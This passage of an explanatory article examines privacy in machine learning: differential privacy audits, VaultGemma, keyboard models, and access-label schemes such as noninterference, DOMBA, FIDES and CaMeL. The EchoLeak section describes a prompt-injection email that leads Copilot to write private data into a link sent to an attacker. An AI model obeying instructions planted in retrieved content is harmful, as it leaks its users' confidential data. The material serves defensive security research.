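DP-SGD's guarantee is correct for the data it receives, but the filter has already processed those data. The guarantee limits the effect of one image, but the photograph's presence has changed 256 images through the filter.

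To measure the damage, the researchers trained 128 models, some with the photograph in the collected data and some without it, and ran a membership attack on the planted images. Such an attack can show that a stated $\varepsilon$ is too low. If it identifies a share $\text{TPR}$ of members while wrongly flagging a share $\text{FPR}$ of non-members, the definition implies

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

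An attack that finds 90% of members and wrongly flags 0.05% of non-members, for example, proves that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 7.5.

| $\varepsilon$ that DP-SGD reported | Estimated minimum for the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

These figures imply error rates too low to measure by counting errors across 128 models, so the researchers probably extrapolated from the spread of the attack's scores. The exact values are therefore less certain than the conclusion that the reported guarantee was wrong.

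Leaving duplicates in the training data weakens the protection for repeated text, but a developer who removes them has to include the filter in the privacy calculation. Hu and colleagues' method for ordinary filters, described earlier, does this. It gives a useful result only if one record can't affect many others, a condition that the planted images break.

An output filter that blocks training text can break the differential privacy guarantee, however privately the developer trained the model, because a single record can determine whether the filter blocks a reply.

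### What private language models lose

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. To test for memorisation, its developers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it wrote the next 50. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

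The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019. The last row comes from Ramesh and colleagues, who had each model write articles on scientific topics and used another language model to check the claims against Wikipedia.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
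| Easier school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of unprotected models from about five years earlier. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is partly due to their different training recipes, not just to privacy protection. Gemma 2 2B trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma and got 50.3% of its claims about science right, but it has twice as many weights.

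Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In the earlier example of a rare photograph, models labelled it correctly 95% of the time if they had trained on it and 20% of the time if they had not. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a tiny $\delta$, training on the photograph could raise the 20% to at most 54%. A private model therefore can't fully learn a rare subtype from one example, but according to Feldman's theory an accurate model must sometimes do so.

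Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained with differential privacy often makes false claims in place of the facts it failed to learn. They fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on Wikipedia articles that were new to it. When it wrote about AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an $\varepsilon$ of 16 and 31.6% with an $\varepsilon$ of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at the stricter setting gave no measurable gain.

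They also tested a tiny model that, like the word counter, predicts the next word from a table of counts. Adding noise to every count made false statements more common. The noise gives some weight to word pairs that never occurred in the training data, so the model sometimes writes them. They found that probability spread in a similar way in the fine-tuned language models.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. With an $\varepsilon$ of 13 or less, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Private models can still learn facts, since VaultGemma answers some trivia questions correctly with an $\varepsilon$ of 2. The experiment used only about 580 sentences per pass, and clipping and noise do the most harm when there is little data.

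Private fine-tuning can be applied to larger models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has fine-tuned models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. The guarantee from private pretraining doesn't cover data used in later fine-tuning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with three ordinary models to examine whether private pretraining still makes a model safer to fine-tune on sensitive data.

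### Phone keyboards

Private training works better for the small models that suggest the next word on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Xu and Zhang reported that Google had launched more than 30 such models by February 2024, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 and $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$. The unit of protection is everything one device contributes, which is much stronger than protecting one sequence, though a person who types on two phones counts as two units.

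The strength of the guarantee depends partly on how many people use the keyboard in a given language. McMahan and colleagues published figures for four models:

| Keyboard language | Estimated devices | Training rounds | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Brazil | 16.6 million | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 2,350 | 3.93 |
| Spanish in Spain | 4.2 million | 1,280 | 3.46 |
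| Portuguese in Portugal | 0.83 million | 320 | 8.19 |

With millions of devices, each needs to take part in only a few rounds. The Brazilian model used each phone at most twice. These models also use a variant of private training in which the noise in one round partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds, so the final model has less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

In autumn 2026, Google reported a new system that improves this further. Phones upload encrypted typing data, which the server can decrypt only inside protected hardware and only for programs that Google has published in a public log. Outside experts can check how those programs add noise. Because the system collects the data before training begins, it can space out each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model, Daly and colleagues reduced $\rho$ from 0.641 to 0.215 without any clear change in typing speed or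 how often people corrected the suggestions. Judging by McMahan and colleagues' figures, $\varepsilon$ fell from about 7.5 to about 4.1.

The largest model Google had trained this way had about ten million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. The good results for keyboards therefore don't show that a chatbot could have the same protection with so little loss in quality.

### What lies outside the guarantee

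The guarantee covers records in the training data, not what a user types into the finished model. If somebody asks about an illness, the reply may reveal the question. Embeddings, prompt caches and logs can expose it too, and none of these leaks depends on how the developer trained the model.

The guarantee covers anything calculated from weights trained with differential privacy and an outsider's own query, because further calculation can't reveal more about the training data than the weights do. If a network stops early on familiar inputs, its response times can therefore leak only a limited amount about its training records, provided that the developer also chose its exit settings with differential privacy. The guarantee doesn't cover other users' messages, which packet sizes and response times can still reveal.

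The guarantee also covers only the results that the developer included in the privacy calculation. If an operator can watch the training, its running time or memory use may reveal something that the calculation left out. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that side channels remain a limitation of their system. Its operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so Google can't claim the extra protection that comes from hiding which records are in a batch.

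Differential privacy doesn't hide facts that many records contain. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, a Google blog post, that the model's output essentially won't reflect a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but the model can generally supply one that appears in many. A rumour about someone can therefore leak if hundreds of people repeat it online, even though differential privacy protects each post.

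A model can also reveal information about people who were never in its training data. If it learns from thousands of customers which purchases suggest pregnancy, it can predict whether a new customer is pregnant. Removing any one customer's records from the training data would hardly change that prediction, so differential privacy permits it even when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

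## Can the rules that track data in ordinary software be applied to a learned model?

Differential privacy gives every record the same protection from everyone. Companies usually need finer rules that let one employee learn everything in a document and another learn nothing. Ordinary software enforces such rules with access lists, and the security labels described in the first section extend the rules to whatever a program computes from the documents.

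A label can be the set of people who may read a piece of data. When two pieces are combined, the label on the result is the set of people on both lists. If Alice, Bob and Charlie may read one memo, and Bob, Charlie and Dana may read another, only Bob and Charlie may read a summary of the two.

Applied to a trained model, this rule causes the same label creep that made the word counter unusable. Each answer takes on the labels of all the training records and of everything in the prompt. If a company trains a model on thousands of private mailboxes, nobody is allowed to read all of them, so nobody is allowed to read the model's answers. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes the lack of control over which training data affect an answer as a major obstacle to training on data that only some users may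 read.

The company can still declassify the model, which means deliberately letting more people see its output than the label allows. Wutschitz and colleagues treat training with differential privacy as one way to do this. The operator chooses an $\varepsilon$, judges the remaining risk acceptable and then treats the weights as public.

### Noninterference for a model

Wutschitz and colleagues also define what it would take to avoid declassifying anything. Let $\ell(x)$ be the set of people who may read document $x$. For a dataset $D$ and a group of users $U$, the projection

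$$D_U=\{x\in D: U\subseteq \ell(x)\}$$

contains the documents that every member of the group may read. Adding a person to the group can only shrink it.

Suppose a firm has four documents:

| Document | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Holiday calendar | Alice, Bob, Charlie |
| Merger plan | Alice, Bob |
| Budget | Bob, Charlie |
| Alice's medical note | Alice |

When Alice works alone, her writing assistant may use the calendar, the merger plan and the medical note. When she edits a text with Bob, it may use only the calendar and the merger plan, and with Charlie, only the calendar. Alice can open the merger plan herself, but the assistant may not use it when she works with Charlie because Charlie would see whatever it wrote from the plan.

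A model component $f$ takes a query $x$, the dataset and the group of users. It satisfies noninterference if, for every group, every query, every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$D_U=D'_U\ \Rightarrow\ \Pr[f(x,D,U)\in S]=\Pr[f(x,D',U)\in S].$$

The definition compares probabilities because training and text generation both involve chance. If the diagnosis in the medical note changes from asthma to migraine, the projection for Alice and Bob stays the same. Every suggestion the assistant might make to them must therefore keep exactly the same probability. Its suggestions to Alice alone may change. A single model trained on all four documents would normally fail this test.

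Wutschitz and colleagues note that this condition is equivalent to differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ if all users may read the data they contribute. The assumption matters because differential privacy ties a record to the person who contributed it, while a label ties it to the people who may read it. A single model that serves everybody can reach $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ only by ignoring the private data, whereas noninterference lets Alice's assistant use everything that Alice may read.

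### Four ways to serve Alice, Bob and Charlie

Wutschitz and colleagues compared four designs:

1. Use a public model and no private data.
2. Fine-tune one model on everybody's data with differential privacy, then declassify it.
3. Fine-tune a separate model for each group of users, on that group's projection.
4. Keep the public model unchanged, and add relevant documents from the group's projection to the prompt at query time. This is called retrieval.

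They tested the designs on scientific papers, treating each paper's authors as the people allowed to read it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, predicted the rest of an abstract from its first tenth. The table gives its perplexity on 50 abstracts. A perplexity of 10 means the predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Design | Noninterference? | Journal articles | Preprints |
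|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | Yes | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| One model fine-tuned on everything | No | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| One model per group | Yes | 8.50 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval of permitted papers | Yes | 8.42 | 8.45 |

The second row is weak evidence about private fine-tuning. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3 did not offer differential privacy, so the researchers fine-tuned without it and assumed a private version could do no better. But on preprints the fine-tuned model was worse than the model it started from, which suggests the fine-tuning went badly.

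Retrieval also had an easy task, because the permitted papers included the one whose abstract the model was completing. In a larger test, the researchers allowed only other papers by the abstract's authors. The gain was smaller, with perplexity falling from the public model's 10.9 to 9.71 for journal articles and from 12.6 to 10.6 for preprints. Papers by a random author made the predictions worse than no papers.

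The practical differences between training a model for each group and using retrieval are larger than the measured ones. Three people form seven possible groups, and 30 people form more than a billion, so training a model for each group soon becomes impossible. If Bob loses access to the merger plan, the company has to retrain every model that was trained on it. With retrieval, the change applies from the next query, and the assistant can show users which documents it used.

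Retrieval puts private text into the prompt, where caches and response times can expose it. The search index may also hold embeddings that an attacker can turn back into text. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2024) add in *DOMBA* that retrieval alone may not teach a model an organisation's writing style or vocabulary, which is a reason to look for ways to train on restricted data while keeping the labels.

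### Permissions inside the model

Tiwari and colleagues divide the model instead of the data store. They train each expert in a mixture-of-experts model on one security domain, such as a department. At query time, the system switches on only the experts the user has permission to use. Each expert has its own label, so the strictest label no longer spreads to the whole model. The design slowed the model by 1.9%. Training on restricted data improved accuracy by 38% on a text collection and by 44–62% on collections of code.

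*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets data owners train the experts themselves. Each owner receives a public model, freezes its weights and trains one additional expert on text that never leaves the owner's computers. The gate that assigns tokens to experts, called a router, uses a separate list of numbers for each expert. To withdraw an owner's data, the operator deletes that owner's expert and list. Seven collections, including news and Reddit posts, stood in for private data. The combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41% across 31 tests.

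An optional last step could weaken this separation. It uses a classifier to find public text that resembles each owner's private data, then adjusts all the router's lists together on that text. The remaining lists would then depend slightly on an owner's data even after the operator had deleted that owner's expert. The attacks on data selection described earlier use the same kind of path.

Such modules work better for a whole department or data owner than for a single document, because anyone allowed to use a module draws on everything it was trained on.

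DOMBA, the method from Segal and colleagues, combines two models so that neither can reveal a secret alone. It divides the access levels, such as departments or projects, into two halves and trains a submodel on each. It then compares the submodels' predictions and keeps the more cautious one for every token. Before comparing, it divides each probability by the geometric mean of that submodel's probabilities for all tokens:

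$$r_i(t)=\frac{p_i(t)}{\text{GM}(p_i)},\qquad p(t)\propto\min\big(r_1(t),r_2(t)\big).$$

Suppose only the first submodel trained on "my PIN is 4921". It gives 4921 a probability of 97% and divides the rest evenly among the other 9,999 possible PINs. The other submodel gives every PIN a probability of one in 10,000. Averaging the two would give 4921 a probability of about 49%. Taking the smaller of the two plain probabilities for each PIN and rescaling would still leave 4921 at 0.3%, because the first submodel gives the other PINs so little. With the division, 4921 ends up at about one in 10,000, the same as a random guess.

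For each access level, DOMBA then fine-tunes the submodel that was not trained on that level's documents, so that users with permission get predictions from two models trained on those documents. The tests used recipes, with an access level for each type of dish, and film reviews, with an access level for each film. DOMBA's perplexity on permitted text was 16.9 for recipes and 42.5 for reviews, compared with 15.6 and 41.6 for a single unprotected model, and 27.9 and 54.2 when each level had its own model. An attack that tried to recognise another level's secrets had an AUC of 0.54 on recipes and 0.62 on reviews, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 against the unprotected model.

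An AUC of 0.62 is still better than guessing, so DOMBA reduces leakage without reaching noninterference. The test model had only 117 million weights, and users have to run two models. The method also fails if the two halves of the documents share secrets. If the budget mentions the merger, for example, both documents have to go to the same submodel. In some organisations, such links may leave no way to split the documents.

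Less resource-intensive designs use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared model. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) uses them to apply an organisation's access rules to a model's answers, and uses membership inference to check how well the separation works. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes pairs of adapters, one trained on the original text and one on text with personal details masked or replaced. A gate selects which to load for each request.

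Other methods build the permission check into what the model learns or computes. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to reason about who may see information before answering. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the model's internal representations at query time, without further training. Tests can measure how often such a check works, but no one can read the rule in the code as they could read an access list.

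*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) identifies a worse problem with models that hide an ability until the prompt contains a password. Anyone with the weights can bring out the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model, without knowing the password. Putting restricted abilities in separate modules avoids this if the operator never releases those modules.

### EchoLeak

Retrieval controls which documents reach the model, but not where the model's answer goes. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, showed why this matters. As United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes, Copilot can draw on an organisation's emails, files and chat messages to answer a question. In simplified form:

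```
context := question + retrieved_files + retrieved_emails
reply := model(context)
display(reply)
```

Anybody can send an employee an email, and its text may then enter the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security reported a flaw called EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email could contain instructions addressed to the model, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions cause the model to collect private data and write them into a web address in its reply, and a request to that address sends the data to the attacker's server. Willison (2025) explains the general pattern.

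Goldman (2025) reported that EchoLeak was the first known attack on an AI agent that needed no click from the victim. Microsoft finalised a patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists no known exploitation.

Wutschitz and colleagues' noninterference would not have prevented this leak. The reply depended only on documents that the employee was allowed to read, including the attacker's email. The leak happened because part of the reply reached the owner of the outside server, who was not on the list for those documents.

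Microsoft later fixed a similar flaw, which STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists with a severity of 7.1 and no known exploitation. In August 2026, Microsoft began previewing a setting that lets administrators keep external emails out of the material Copilot uses. Asböck (2026) reports in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that the setting is off by default. Turning it on blocks one route into Copilot, but Copilot then can't help with an email from a customer.

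### Tracking labels around the model

A program can block this kind of flow without interpreting the email, because the model cannot send anything by itself. The model outputs a request for a tool, such as one that sends a message, and ordinary code can check labels before it runs or rejects the request.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES on this principle. It gives every piece of data two labels. One lists the people who may read the data, and the other records whether the data come from a trusted source. Anything computed partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted. FIDES then applies rules of two kinds before it runs a tool:

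- An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that influenced the request is trusted.
- Data may go out only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers.

Label creep returns at once if the program tracks the conversation as a whole. After the model has read one outside email, its whole context is untrusted, and it can no longer perform any action that requires trust. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and add any meeting request to the calendar:

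1. A tool fetches the emails. FIDES stores their text in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names.
2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no.
3. The planning model sees that one answer.
4. If it is yes, the separate model copies the date and the participants into another variable.
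5. The planning model asks for the calendar tool and gives the variable's name. FIDES fills in the contents.

A malicious email can still cause a false yes or a wrong date. But its instructions never reach the model that chooses the tools, so they cannot turn a calendar entry into a payment. The operator has to accept a small exception to the rules, because one bit of untrusted information influences the plan.

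Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated offices, banks, travel services and Slack workspaces. They left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which few of these tasks needed. Without a defence, 152 attack attempts succeeded. A defence that asked the model to drop unnecessary tools before starting let 20 through, and FIDES with its rules switched on let none through. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

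| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the whole conversation | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about half of the tasks, compared with 84% without tracking and 42% with a single label. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that handled the variables better, FIDES's lead over the single label grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Better models should recover more of the lost tasks, but not all of them, because some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

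The perfect score against attacks depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a type of data, such as the body of an email, as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know which types of data future attacks will use, so it would have to either mark more data as untrusted, in which case the system would complete fewer tasks, or risk missing some attacks.

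FIDES would also need adjusting to stop an attack like EchoLeak. Its basic form checks tool calls but treats replies to the user as harmless, and EchoLeak sent data out through a link in a reply. Costa and colleagues allow for checking replies too, which operators should do if their software loads links or images automatically.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors also published in 2025, tracks labels through a written program. Its planning model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and checks every tool call. An engineer can read the plan like ordinary software.

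*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor choice for this purpose. For example, an error can make a Python program jump to a different line. If the error depends on a secret, the jump is an implicit flow, like the branch in Denning and Denning's example, and a checker has trouble finding all such jumps in advance. The paper recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions, which would give stronger guarantees about where data can go.

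### Choices, timings and weights

Labels around a model track data that move from one place to another but miss several other kinds of flow. Costa and colleagues prove that their design, FIDES, satisfies explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference because it ignores implicit flows. Suppose an agent reads a private medical email and, only if the news is bad, calls a tool that needs no input and opens a clinic's booking page. The call contains nothing from the email, but the clinic's website records the visit. To prevent this, FIDES would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads something private.

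The proof also doesn't cover timing or packet sizes. Hiding text in variables may even add a signal. In the calendar example, the agent queries the separate model again only if it has found a meeting request, so someone watching the encrypted traffic could count the messages to infer whether it found one.

Training records stored in the weights are a larger gap. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which continues this line of work, assumes that the planning model is trusted, as FIDES and CaMeL do. FIDES also treats the model as public. So if a company has fine-tuned its model on staff emails, a memorised phone number can appear in a message labelled public and pass every check. The approach best suits a model that was trained only on public data and receives private documents through retrieval. Even then, it does not protect personal details in the public training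 data.

### When the label is wrong

All these systems rely on the data being labelled correctly. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to work out who may read it, although one of them may have shared it more widely. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that an attacker could also quietly give a victim access to a poisoned document, which retrieval would then treat like any other permitted file.

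Commercial products simplify the labels as well. According to Microsoft, when Copilot writes something from several labelled files, the new text gets the highest-priority label. This matches Denning's rule if each label is strictly tighter than the one below it. But if one label admits only the finance team and another only the medical team, only people in both teams should see the combined text, and neither label sets that limit. Microsoft also lists cases where the new text does not inherit a label, such as some encrypted files whose owners chose the permitted readers themselves.

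A correct label protects data only if the software enforces it. In January 2026, a code error caused Copilot Chat to summarise emails in users' Sent and Draft folders that were labelled "confidential" and should have been excluded. *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement to ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Microsoft corrected the fault with a configuration update.
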